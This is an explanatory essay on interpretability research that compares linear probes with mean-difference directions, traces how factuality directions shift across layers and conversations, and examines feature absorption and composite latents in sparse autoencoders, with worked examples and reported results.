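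Distractors can also lead researchers to false conclusions about what a network uses. To test whether an output is sensitive to a concept, researchers often take the dot product of the concept's vector with the output's gradient, whose entries give the change in the output per unit change in each coordinate. If the output in the example depends only on the second coordinate and has gradient (0, 1), the dot product with δ is 0. This is correct, because true and false statements have the same average second coordinate. The dot product with the probe (1, −0.8) is −0.8, which wrongly suggests that truth lowers the output. Pahde and colleagues found the same kind of error in a two-dimensional simulation, where its size depended on the distractor's angle.

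### Why a probe is not a displacement

The mean difference is a displacement, and a displacement changes differently from a probe when the coordinates change, as the earlier example of doubling one coordinate showed. Yao and colleagues give the general rule. Suppose an invertible matrix A turns every activation h into Ah. A displacement v then becomes Av, because h + v turns into Ah + Av. A probe w must give the same reading as before, so its new version w′ has to satisfy

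w′ᵀAh = wᵀh for every h,

which gives w′ = A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A.

The formulas for δ and the discriminant follow these rules automatically. In the new coordinates the mean difference is Aδ and the covariance is AΣAᵀ, so the discriminant becomes

(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹Aδ = A⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹A⁻¹Aδ = A⁻ᵀ(Σ⁻¹δ).

One can always choose A so that AΣAᵀ is the identity matrix, meaning that the activations vary equally in all directions. The mean difference and the discriminant are then the same vector, so their cosine is 1, although the activations contain the same information as before. (This doesn't settle whether a particular network could be rewritten in those coordinates without changing its outputs.) So a cosine below 1 between a probe and a mean difference, such as 0.78, doesn't by itself show that the network has two features.

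Yao and colleagues prove that the only rule that converts probes into displacements consistently under every invertible change of coordinates is the one that converts them all to zero. Choosing an inner product, which fixes lengths and angles, gives a conversion that holds only under changes that preserve those lengths and angles. If only the direction matters, the conversion also holds under uniform rescaling. Sadeghi and Becker's intermediate directions depend on such a choice, because the term λI treats all the existing coordinates alike, as does the usual penalty on large weights in a trained probe.

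The difference matters when researchers transfer a direction between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of their three models on neutral text. They transferred mean differences using the map from the source model to the target, and probes using the transpose of the map from the target to the source. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The transferred mean differences had 44 to 93% of the steering effect of the target model's own mean differences, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by thresholds fixed in advance. Some of the loss may also come from the maps, which fitted the texts about truth and sentiment less well than neutral text.

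### Whether two vectors can serve one variable

The network may still have a single variable for truth, with one vector that writes it into the activation and another that reads it out. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) describes concepts in vision networks this way, giving each one a strength, an encoding direction that the strength multiplies, and a decoding direction whose dot product with the activation recovers the strength. In synthetic data with known pairs, their method found both directions of each pair. A dictionary's encoder row and decoder column are another such pair, and they too can differ when there is interference to remove.

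Multiplying the probe by the covariance matrix gives a vector along the mean difference. In the example, Σ(1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0), which points along δ. This doesn't support the reply, because it holds for any two groups of activations, however arbitrary the labels, and so can't be evidence that the network has a variable for the label. If we labelled statements by whether their number of letters is even, the probe and the mean difference would be related in the same way.

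An experiment could test the reply that these directions all belong to one variable. If there is one variable and δ is the direction that writes it, then only the part of a push that lies along δ should affect the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker used this assumption to predict where in their series steering would work best, and they were right in all six cases. The sentiment directions that steered better than δ count against the assumption, though less strongly after the test with matching texts. For a single layer and similar texts, then, it is reasonable to treat the probe and the mean difference as two vectors for one variable. The reply is harder to defend when the layer or the context changes.

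### From one layer to the next

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) computed mean differences at every layer of 29 language models for 17 concepts, including sentiment but not truth. The closest concept to truth was deception, but human raters accepted only about 63% of its text pairs as contrasting deception with its absence. Henry also measured how well each layer separated texts with the concept from texts without it. This separation rises and falls with depth, so Henry divided each model into segments around the peaks, about two per concept, and compared the mean differences at the first and last layers of each segment.

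The average cosine similarity was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees, and 15% of the 493 combinations of model and concept were below 0.1. Estimation error alone would not normally produce such a low value. When Henry split the texts in half and computed the direction from each half at the same layer, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 in seven of the eight models tested, though only 0.76 in the eighth.

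The figure of 0.285 depends on how the network's layers are divided into segments, because wider segments give lower cosines. Comparing it with the 0.97 also needs some caution, since Henry measured the 0.97 at the layer where separation peaks, and the direction at the start of a segment is probably noisier. The largest change between neighbouring layers depends less on the choice of segments, and it corresponds to an average cosine of 0.62.

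Henry estimated each layer's direction separately, so the estimated direction could change between layers without the network rotating the original one. Because layers add to the residual stream, the mean difference after a layer is the mean difference before it plus the mean difference of the layer's output. Suppose the mean difference is (1, 0) at first and later layers add (0, 3.36). The cosine between the old and new directions is then 0.285, although the original component is unchanged. A later layer that reads the first coordinate would get the same difference as an earlier one. Henry's cosines don't distinguish this from a case in which the original component disappears.

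Even if the direction eventually settles, Henry's results don't show that the settled version is the real one. Henry removed each direction from the activations and measured how much separation was left at the final layer. Directions from just after each segment did better than directions from the peaks inside the segments in 69% of cases. But they did better than directions from other layers at a similar depth only 53% of the time, which is no better than chance, so their advantage came from being later in the network.

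The best layer for steering isn't always the best one for reading either. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," which have a single correct next word. At layer 5, a small non-linear network trained on the activations predicted the right word for 91% of these sequences. Applying the model's own output vectors directly to the activations gave no correct words before layer 18. Steering with a mean difference towards a chosen word had no effect at layer 13 and worked well at layer 24. But Sadeghi and Becker successfully steered truthfulness and sentiment a little before the middle of their models, so there may be no single best depth for all concepts. Billa's result may depend on steering towards one particular word.

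### Changes within one conversation

Even with the method and layer fixed, the same direction can give opposite readings at different points in a text. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, supplied both possible answers and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a linear probe to recognise factual answers. With nothing else in the context, the probe clearly separated right from wrong answers to new questions.

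Lampinen and colleagues then told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. After a few example answers, the probe classified wrong answers as factual and right ones as not factual. The readings of a probe for ethical answers reversed too. They suspected that their probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. So they trained a new probe to recognise factual answers, using examples from both ordinary contexts and opposite day.

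They tested this probe on two longer conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Readings for general science questions stayed about the same. For questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, they reversed. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

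| Questions | Correct with no prior context | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

Gemma had not written either conversation, but repeating the consciousness conversation with Gemma's own replies gave similar results. The 12-billion-parameter version also showed reversals, though weaker ones, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Science fiction stories, even one about a language model that becomes conscious, had much less effect than conversations.

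These results can be reconciled with one variable, but it would have to be renamed from "truth" to something like "true according to the character the model is playing". Someone who plays opposite day still believes what they believed before, whereas a character who claims to be a god has different beliefs about chakras but not about sound in a vacuum. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, a new label would let the direction still count as one concept. However, the Othello label came from the rules of the game, while this one comes from the results.

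The new label makes testable predictions. When Lampinen and colleagues used a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth with each speaker, as predicted. They also added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticises its earlier claims. The readings recovered only partly, although they should have recovered fully if the character had simply changed back. The separation for general facts unexpectedly got worse.

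The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues steered with a different direction, taken from the position just before the answer, that pushed the model towards "yes" when there was no prior context. After the conversation about chakras, the same direction made the model say "no" more often, but after the one about consciousness it had much the same effect as with no context. So a direction that steers correctly in one long conversation may fail in another. This experiment doesn't show that the model uses the factuality direction, which came from a different position in the text. Lampinen and colleagues also tested only a few conversations.

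### The number three in digits and fingers

Changing the setting can do more than reverse a direction's reading. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested whether each of 46 vision models uses the same direction for going from two to three in handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. Within each setting, they paired every image of two with a similar image of three and subtracted the activations. They then checked whether the differences pointed the same way within and between settings.

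Across ten concepts, the differences agreed better than chance in 99.1% of tests within a setting, but in only 52.2% of tests between settings. The between-setting figure was 46.9% for two and three, 99.3% for dog and horse, and 94.6% for young and old. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that the visual signs of dog and horse or young and old, such as shape or wrinkles, stay the same across settings, whereas three fingers look nothing like the digit 3.

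The results also depended on the model. In a vision transformer trained to classify images, 8 of the 12 comparisons between number settings were indistinguishable from chance. In a CLIP model, trained to match images with captions, all 12 were above chance, perhaps because captions use the same word for three of anything. Even in CLIP, the cosines between settings were only 0.08 to 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within settings.

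A low cosine doesn't rule out a single shared variable, so Sonthalia and colleagues tested whether the direction from one setting could tell twos from threes in another. This worked better in models whose directions agreed more between settings. The direction alone was not enough, though, and they had to adjust the zero point for each new setting using five labelled images of each number. In models where the directions don't agree, such as the image classifier, a direction learned from the digits is of little help with the fingers, even though a person who knows that three fingers and the digit 3 have something in common can label both "three".

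## Arabic script and first letters: what the strength of activation shows

A direction that separates twos from threes gives each image a number, and someone has to choose the threshold that turns it into a yes or no. A dictionary's latent also gives each token a number, which is zero for most tokens and positive for a few. A larger number could mean that the text contains more of the concept, that the concept is more certain to be present, or neither. Some concepts don't come in amounts. A character either belongs to the Arabic script or doesn't, so if the strength of an Arabic-script latent varies, it must reflect something other than amount.

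### How often a weak activation is Arabic

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries on the activations of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer, not on its residual stream. The dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 latents. One of these was active mainly on text in the Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu share.

To check this label on millions of tokens, they needed an automatic substitute for a human reader. They gave each token s the score

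log [P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)],

which compares how common the token is in Arabic-script text with how common it is in the whole training data. The script occupies known ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, which makes this easy to estimate. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. A token that occurs nowhere else is therefore 1/0.0013, or about 770, times as common in Arabic text as in the data overall, and its score is about 6.6. A full stop that is equally common everywhere scores 0.

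Of the tokens on which the latent was active, 81% were in Arabic script. The share was 25% where the latent was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5, so a researcher can use the strength of activation to judge how likely a token is to be in Arabic script. Even weak activation is good evidence, because 25% is about 190 times the base rate of 0.13%.

The weak cases need not reflect uncertainty in the network. Some may be errors in the score. Bricken and colleagues sampled tokens where the score disagreed with a latent that responds to DNA sequences, and the latent was right in all but two cases. The score had missed sequences such as "TGG AGT" because of the space. Other weak cases may come from a latent that points at a slight angle to the feature it should have found. Suppose the encoder row is 0.98 times the direction for Arabic plus 0.2 times a perpendicular direction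 for Hebrew. An Arabic token of strength 5 then gives a reading of 4.9, and a Hebrew token of strength 5 gives a reading of 1. The strong readings are all Arabic and the weak ones are a mixture, although the network has represented both scripts at full strength.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second network on the same data from a different random start. Its dictionary had a very similar latent, which was more specific than the first at strengths between 0 and 1. So at least some of the impurity at low strengths seems to come from the particular latent rather than from how such networks represent Arabic.

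In a one-layer network, the strength also determines how much the latent affects the output. Apart from a rescaling step, the latent adds its strength times a fixed weight to the score of each possible next token. If the weight for some Arabic character were 0.5, a strength of 1 would multiply the odds of that character by e^0.5, or 1.6, and a strength of 5 would multiply them by 12. When Bricken and colleagues set the latent to zero, the network got worse at predicting Arabic characters, especially where the latent had been more active. So in this network, a stronger activation does more to make Arabic text likely. They saw no conclusive argument that this holds in deeper networks, where later layers process the activation further.

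The latent is also inactive on some Arabic text. In a random sample, it was inactive on five occurrences of the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"), and a different Arabic-script latent was active on exactly those five. Many Arabic characters span two tokens, and the latent is usually active only on the second, while another latent is active on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activation strength and the Arabic score was 0.74.

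### The Golden Gate Bridge and other bridges

Texts about the Golden Gate Bridge can't be identified by a range of characters, as Arabic script can. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) therefore used a language model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well a text matched a latent's label. They trained dictionaries with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a smaller model and one of Anthropic's commercial models, and chose four latents that seemed easy to interpret. Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each latent.

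The strongest activations all matched well, as with Arabic script, but the weaker activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent included other bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions. Uncertainty probably doesn't explain these, because a text that names a different bridge leaves little doubt about which bridge it means. Activation strength seems more likely to measure resemblance to the Golden Gate Bridge. But if the network had separate directions for the Golden Gate Bridge and for monuments in general, a latent at a slight angle to the first would give the same pattern, and the ratings fit both explanations.

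These ratings start from tokens on which the latent is active, so they measure specificity (the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active) but not sensitivity (the probability that the latent is active when the concept is present). To measure sensitivity, researchers at Anthropic later had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short texts for their relevance to each of the four concepts, whether or not the latent was active. Too few of the texts were about the Golden Gate Bridge to assess that latent. The other three latents did not match their labels perfectly. There was some evidence that several latents together cover a broad topic, but it was unclear whether this could explain all the mismatches.

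### The best examples and the choice of threshold

People usually name a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active, which makes almost any label seem more accurate than it is. Among 20 tokens on which the Arabic latent's strength is above 5, we would expect 19 or 20 to be in Arabic script. We would expect 16 among 20 chosen at random from all the tokens on which it is active, and only 5 among 20 on which it is barely active. The top examples also can't include Arabic text that the latent misses, because it is active on all of them.

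Bricken and colleagues had seen this problem with neurons, many of which seem to respond to one thing until one looks at their weaker activations. They therefore divided each latent's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each. One of the researchers, rating blind, scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. Intervals with stronger activation fitted the overall label better. The latents still scored far higher than the neurons, with a median of 12 against 0. Anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

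A threshold t turns the graded strength into a yes-or-no concept, which counts as present when the strength is above t. For the Arabic latent, raising t from 0 to 5 increases specificity from 81% to 98% but misses more Arabic text. For the bridge latent, the threshold also changes the label. The latent picks out the Golden Gate Bridge at a high threshold and something more like famous landmarks at a low one. The direction is the same, so the concept depends on both the direction and the threshold. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes this explicit by defining a feature's region as all activations for which the latent's strength lies between a lower and an upper limit, though in practice it uses the 25 strongest examples.

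The online essay *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* accepts that very strong activations of the latent correspond to the bridge, but warns against identifying a feature with its strongest examples. In the discussion below the essay, one participant proposed ignoring activations under about half of the maximum. This would make labels more reliable but would not describe what the network computes, because a latent at 40% of its maximum still adds 40% of its maximum vector to the reconstructed activation, and later layers can react to that. Another participant imagined that a latent might combine the bridge with positive sentiment. Researchers would then understand the latent when the bridge dominates, but not when both parts are weak.

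### The latent for words that start with S

A threshold can remove false alarms, but it can't find cases where the latent is not active at all. Studying these cases requires a concept whose presence is known for every token. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used the first letter of a word. They gave a language model a few examples, such as "tartan" starting with T and "mirth" with M, and then asked for the first letter of "dog". They recorded the activation at "dog", where the model has to have the letter ready for later use.

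Most of their tests were on Gemma-2-2B, for which Google DeepMind has published a large collection of dictionaries with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. They also trained their own dictionaries on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each letter, they trained a linear probe and looked for the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe, which usually gave one or a few clear candidates. But no dictionary's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did. The letter latents missed many words in dictionaries with few active latents per token. They missed fewer in dictionaries with many active latents, but gave more false alarms.

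In one dictionary for layer 3, a latent seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines specificity and sensitivity, was 0.81 out of 1. But it was inactive on the word "short", even though the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. A different latent, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, was active instead.

The "short" latent carried the information about the letter. Its cosine similarity with the probe for S was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on "short" it activated about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does on words starting with S, so it added about the same amount of the S direction to the activation. Setting it to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, and no other latent had a comparable effect. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the latent's decoder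 column and repeated the test, setting the latent to zero had no significant effect. The model had therefore been using the S component rather than something else about the word.

Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. An activation can contain S even when the S latent's strength is zero, and lowering the threshold would not help. The Arabic latent's failure to activate on "al-" looks similar, although Bricken and colleagues did not test whether the other latent's direction included part of the Arabic latent's direction.

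To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues first had to distinguish absorption from a harmless split of one letter across several latents. In one dictionary, for example, one latent covered lowercase "l" and another uppercase "L", and together they covered the letter well. So for each letter, the researchers added latents to a combined probe as long as each new one raised its F1 score by more than 0.03. They then looked for words on which all of these latents were inactive but the linear probe still gave the right letter. They counted such a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect on the model's answer met two conditions. Its cosine similarity with the linear probe had to be above 0.025, and its effect had to exceed the next latent's by at least 1.0, measured as the score of the right letter minus the average score of the others. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed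 words divided by the number of words that the linear probe got right.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. It differed widely between letters and showed no clear pattern across layers. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out words on which the main latent is weakly active and words on which several latents share the absorbed direction. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt and changing the activation at the word has little effect. The researchers chose the cut-offs by inspecting examples, but report that other values within a fairly wide range would work as well.

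Absorption may also explain some uneven results when the researchers tried to change the model's answer. They set the latent for the correct letter to zero and the latent for another letter to its usual strength. With the best dictionaries at layers 7 to 9, the model often gave the new letter, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. If a word-specific latent still supplies the original letter, setting the letter latent to zero will not remove that information.

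### Why the sparsity penalty causes absorption

Suppose the network has a direction s for "starts with S" and a perpendicular direction w for whatever is specific to the word "short". If we ignore what is specific to "sun", its activation is s, while the activation for "short" is s + w. A dictionary with two latents can rebuild both activations perfectly with either s and w or s and s + w as its decoder columns.

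| | Strengths with columns s and w | Strengths with columns s and s + w |
|---|---|---|
| "sun", activation s | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| "short", activation s + w | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Penalty for "short" | 2λ | λ |

The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so the dictionaries differ only in the penalty on the strengths, which is lower for the second. The encoder can easily produce the strengths this requires. If the row for the S latent is s − w, its dot product with "sun" is 1 and its dot product with "short" is 1 − 1 = 0. The latent's decoder column is still exactly the direction for "starts with S", but the latent fires on words that start with S except "short".

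In the basic dictionary described earlier, all columns have length 1, so the column for "short" has to be (s + w)/√2, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is about 1.41λ, which is still less than 2λ.

Absorption can also be partial. Chanin and colleagues describe its degree by a number δ between 0 and 1, where the encoder row for S is s − δw and the column for "short" is w + δs. On the word "short", the S latent has strength 1 − δ and the "short" latent has strength 1. If p is the probability that both features are present and r the probability that only s is, the average penalty is

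λ[p(2 − δ) + r],

and the reconstruction stays perfect for every δ. The penalty falls by λp for each unit of δ, so training pushes δ towards 1 whenever p is above zero. The argument needs "short" to occur only together with "starts with S", which is true by definition. Many other concepts are related in this way, such as dogs and animals.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the derivation in an experiment with known features. They generated activations from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature was present 25% of the time and the other three were each present 5% of the time. When the features occurred independently, a dictionary with four latents recovered all of them. When one of the rare features occurred only together with the common one, its latent absorbed the common feature's direction, and the other two latents were unaffected. For these frequencies, p is 0.05 and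 r is 0.20, so full absorption reduces the average penalty for the two features from 0.30λ to 0.25λ.

In another version, the common feature varied in strength. When it appeared alone at strength 1.00, its latent also had a strength of 1.00. When the rare feature was also present, the latent's strength was 0.22 for a true strength of 1.00, 0.12 for 0.90 and 0 for 0.75. These values fit the true strength minus 0.78, or zero if that is negative. The other latent supplies a fixed amount of the common feature, and the feature's own latent supplies only the rest. Interpreting a low value here requires checking which other latents are active, since the value indicates neither a small amount of the feature nor doubt about its presence.

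Absorption also happens when the rare feature sometimes occurs without the common one. When this was true of 5% of the rare feature's occurrences, the activation of the common feature's latent still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 when both features were present. Replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents didn't prevent absorption, because covering two features with one latent lets another latent be active for a third feature.

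For the same reason, Chanin and colleagues conclude that adjusting the size of a dictionary or its sparsity is not enough. The possible remedies they list include penalties that take account of the hierarchy between features. For example, the penalty could be the strength of the "short" latent plus the strength of whichever is stronger, the S latent or the "short" latent. With columns of length 1, the penalty for the word "short" would be 1 + 1 = 2 with separate latents and 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83 with absorption, so training would no longer favour absorption. However, researchers would have to know in advance which latents belong together, which is one of the things they hope to learn from a dictionary.

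Chanin and colleagues also suggest looking for differences between a latent's encoder and its decoder. In the example, the row s − w has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the column s. But removing interference can also produce a difference like this, so the difference doesn't prove absorption.

Absorption is more of a problem for latents than for directions. A linear probe can still detect "starts with S" in the activation for "short", and the model still uses that component of the activation. So the network may well have one direction for this concept, even though the latent that points along it is an unreliable indicator of when the concept is present.

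### Strength that represents position

Even with perfect measurement, a higher activation might not mean more of a concept. Lee and colleagues' counterexamples to the linear hypothesis include a 2024 paper by Csordás and colleagues on GRUs, recurrent networks that read a text one token at a time. These networks represented some concepts, including a token's position, in concentric layers, like an onion.

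In a simplified version, suppose a network represents the letters A, B and C with perpendicular directions a, b and c. It stores the first of two different letters at strength 1 and the second at strength 0.1, so AB is a + 0.1b and BA is b + 0.1a. Along direction a, a reading of 1 means that A came first, 0.1 means that it came second and 0 means that it did not occur. The reading of 0.1 reflects A's position, not a smaller amount of the letter or lower confidence that it is present.

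A single threshold on a can separate the sequences that start with A from the rest. It can't separate those with A in second place, because their reading lies between those of the other two groups. No other linear probe can do it either. Let u be a probe's weight for a, and m the average of its weights for b and c. The average reading is m + 0.1u for BA and CA, u + 0.1m for AB and AC, and 1.1m for BC and CB. The first average is higher than the second only if m is larger than u, and higher than the third only if u is larger than m, so it can't be higher than both.

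Networks like this break a condition that Olah set out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. A feature's vector should lengthen as the feature becomes more intense, allowing for a constant offset in the zero point, and only a change in the vector's angle should change its meaning. In the example, stretching 0.1a to a changes "A came second" into "A came first". Olah thought that most methods would need little change to handle features that form planes or curves, but that if features did not add and scale, researchers would have to reconsider even how to interpret a network's weights.

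Arabic script and first letters cannot test this condition because they do not have degrees of intensity. The Golden Gate Bridge latent seems to violate it, since its weak activations are about other landmarks, but the cause could be the dictionary rather than the network. A proper test would need a concept whose intensity is known independently, such as how favourable a review is, as measured by its star rating. It would also need to measure the feature by something other than the strength of a single latent, because partial absorption can reduce that strength to 0.22 even when the feature is fully present.

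## The Einstein feature: whether a direction is basic or a sum of others

When a dictionary absorbs "starts with S" into its latent for "short", the latent's direction is the sum of the direction for "starts with S" and another direction. You can't tell from the vectors alone which of the three is made from the other two, because if c = a + b, then a = c − b. Even the axis (1, 0) can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, such as 0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1).

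Calling a direction basic therefore requires a further criterion. One is sparsity, which favours directions that can reconstruct each activation as a sum of only a few of them. Another is description length, the total number of bits needed to store the directions and to describe the activations with them. A third is whether later layers use the direction. These criteria can give different answers for the same direction, such as a latent for Albert Einstein.

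### A dictionary trained on a dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether dictionaries find a set of units that is complete, atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones) and unique, which would also require that the random start of training makes no difference. They began with a dictionary of 49,152 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Each decoder column in it is a list of 768 numbers, just like an activation, so they could use the columns as data and train a second dictionary on them. It writes the column dᵢ as

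dᵢ ≈ q + y₁m₁ + y₂m₂ + … + y₂₃₀₄m₂₃₀₄,

where q is an offset and, on average, only four of the strengths y are above zero. The directions m belong to what Leask and colleagues call meta-latents. There are far fewer meta-latents than columns, so training has to find directions that many columns share.

A language model, GPT-4o-mini, described each original latent from texts on which it was active. It then described what the latents that shared a meta-latent had in common. Three of the resulting decompositions were:

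| Latent | Meta-latents active on it |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | German; famous people; scientists and their work; astronomy; electricity; an initial capital E |
| Rugby | playing sports; leagues; Ireland; actions in general; an initial R |
| Android operating system | mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

A person asked about Einstein would list some of these parts, but the capital E concerns only the spelling of the name. To test the descriptions, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. Some of this agreement comes from the method, because the description of a part like "German" was based on the descriptions of latents that contain it.

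The four or so parts explain 55% of the variance of the decoder columns. This is far more than chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector with 768 entries. But 45% is left unexplained, so the Einstein direction is not simply the sum of its parts. The remainder could be a component specific to Einstein or error.

Directions similar to these parts also appear in ordinary dictionaries of about the same size trained directly on the activations, so the parts are not just an artifact of the second dictionary. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the most similar ones from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. But this doesn't show that "scientist" and "German" are basic, because the second dictionary's training also favours sparse sums, and a third dictionary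 trained on its 2,304 columns could split those too.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards an Einstein latent

Suppose the network has perpendicular directions s for "scientist", g for "German" and f for "famous", each of length 1, and that the activation for Einstein is s + g + f. A dictionary can reconstruct it with three latents of strength 1, at a penalty of 3λ. It can also use one latent whose column is (s + g + f)/√3, which has length 1. This latent has strength √3, so the penalty is about 1.73λ. For n such features, the penalties are nλ and λ√n, so the difference grows with n.

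The saving is the same whether the network has circuits that respond to Einstein in particular or only uses the three features separately. So an Einstein latent is weak evidence that the network treats Einstein as a unit.

The dictionary needs a spare entry, because it still has to represent other scientists and other Germans. Chanin and colleagues' toy dictionary had exactly as many latents as there were features, which may be why it recovered independent features correctly. With spare entries, the penalty favours sums even when the features are independent. In Smith's example of coloured shapes, the penalty is 1.41λ per shape with nine latents for the combinations, compared with 2λ with six latents for single colours and shapes. Absorption, by contrast, depends on one feature rarely or never occurring without the other.

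Description length also includes the bits needed to store the extra entry. Naming one of 2,304 entries takes about 11.2 bits, so describing Einstein with four of them takes 44.7 bits, ignoring their strengths. Giving Einstein its own entry reduces this to 11.2 bits, saving 33.5 bits per mention. Storing the new column takes 768 numbers, or 6,144 bits at 8 bits each, so the entry reduces the total length after about 180 mentions. By this criterion, Einstein would be basic in a large collection of texts but a rarely mentioned colleague would not, although the network might handle both names the same way. For coloured shapes that all occur equally often, the six simple latents give the shorter total description. Picking one of nine combinations takes as many bits as picking one of three colours and then one of three shapes, but the longer dictionary takes more bits to store.

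### What larger dictionaries add

Bricken and colleagues had noticed that latents often split as dictionaries grow, which is called feature splitting. One of their latents was active on base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, one each for letters, digits and base64 text that encodes ordinary characters. If splitting were the only effect of size, a small dictionary would be coarse but complete.

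To see what else changes, Leask and colleagues moved latents between eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with sizes from 768 to 98,304. If adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduces the reconstruction error, the latent adds information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error increases, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they classed a latent as new when its cosine similarity with every column of the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

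By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smallest dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Adding all the new latents reduced the error by almost 10%, so the smallest dictionary was incomplete, not just coarse. Some of the other latents each resembled several latents in the smallest dictionary, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square".

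The cut-off of 0.7 is a rough guide, though. The Einstein column in the example has a cosine of 1/√3, or 0.58, with each of s, g and f, so the rule would class it as new even if the smaller dictionary had all three. Some of the 657 may therefore be sums as well. A sum of two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just above the cut-off, so the rule would not class it as new. On two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Leask and colleagues had to lower the cut-off to 0.4.

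No dictionary size stood out as the right one. The reconstruction error for GPT-2 fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.33 with 24,576, 1.21 with 49,152 and 1.14 with 98,304, and the gains shrank gradually. When Leask and colleagues used single latents to detect known properties, such as the sentiment of a product review, the best size depended on the property. They advise researchers to try several sizes and choose one for the task at hand. They studied only two models and no dictionary with millions of latents, and they were unsure whether canonical units exist.

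### Training against sums

If training rewards sums, one could try to penalise them. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained both dictionaries at the same time and added to the first one's loss a multiple of the average of

exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖²/σ²),

where d̂ᵢ is the second dictionary's reconstruction of column dᵢ and σ² sets how quickly the penalty fades. The term is close to 1 for a column that is easy to rebuild from the shared directions and close to 0 for one that is hard to rebuild.

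On GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between the firing of pairs of latents by 7.5%. A language model's score for how well a description predicts a latent's activity rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reconstruction error also rose, by 9.3%. With a stronger penalty, the correlations rose above their original level and the error increased by 13 to 20%. Levinson suggests that the stronger penalty pushes directions apart even when their similarity reflects something real in the data.

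It is also hard to tell from the examples whether a latent has become more basic. The ordinary dictionary had one latent for the word "too", while the penalised one had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". The two new latents had lower description scores (0.681 and 0.174) than the original (0.727), although the split looks like an improvement. Levinson also concedes that Einstein may be a good use of a dictionary entry, so an entry that is easy to rebuild from others is not always a mistake.

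### Smith's argument against a fixed stock of atoms

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith argues that making dictionaries larger will not settle whether basic features exist, although a defender of them could say that nobody has yet trained the right dictionary. In the limit, a dictionary could have one latent for every activation in the data. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single latent, but it would only list the data and explain nothing. Smith compares it to Funes, a Borges character who remembers everything and gives every number its own name, but can't grasp what a number system is for.

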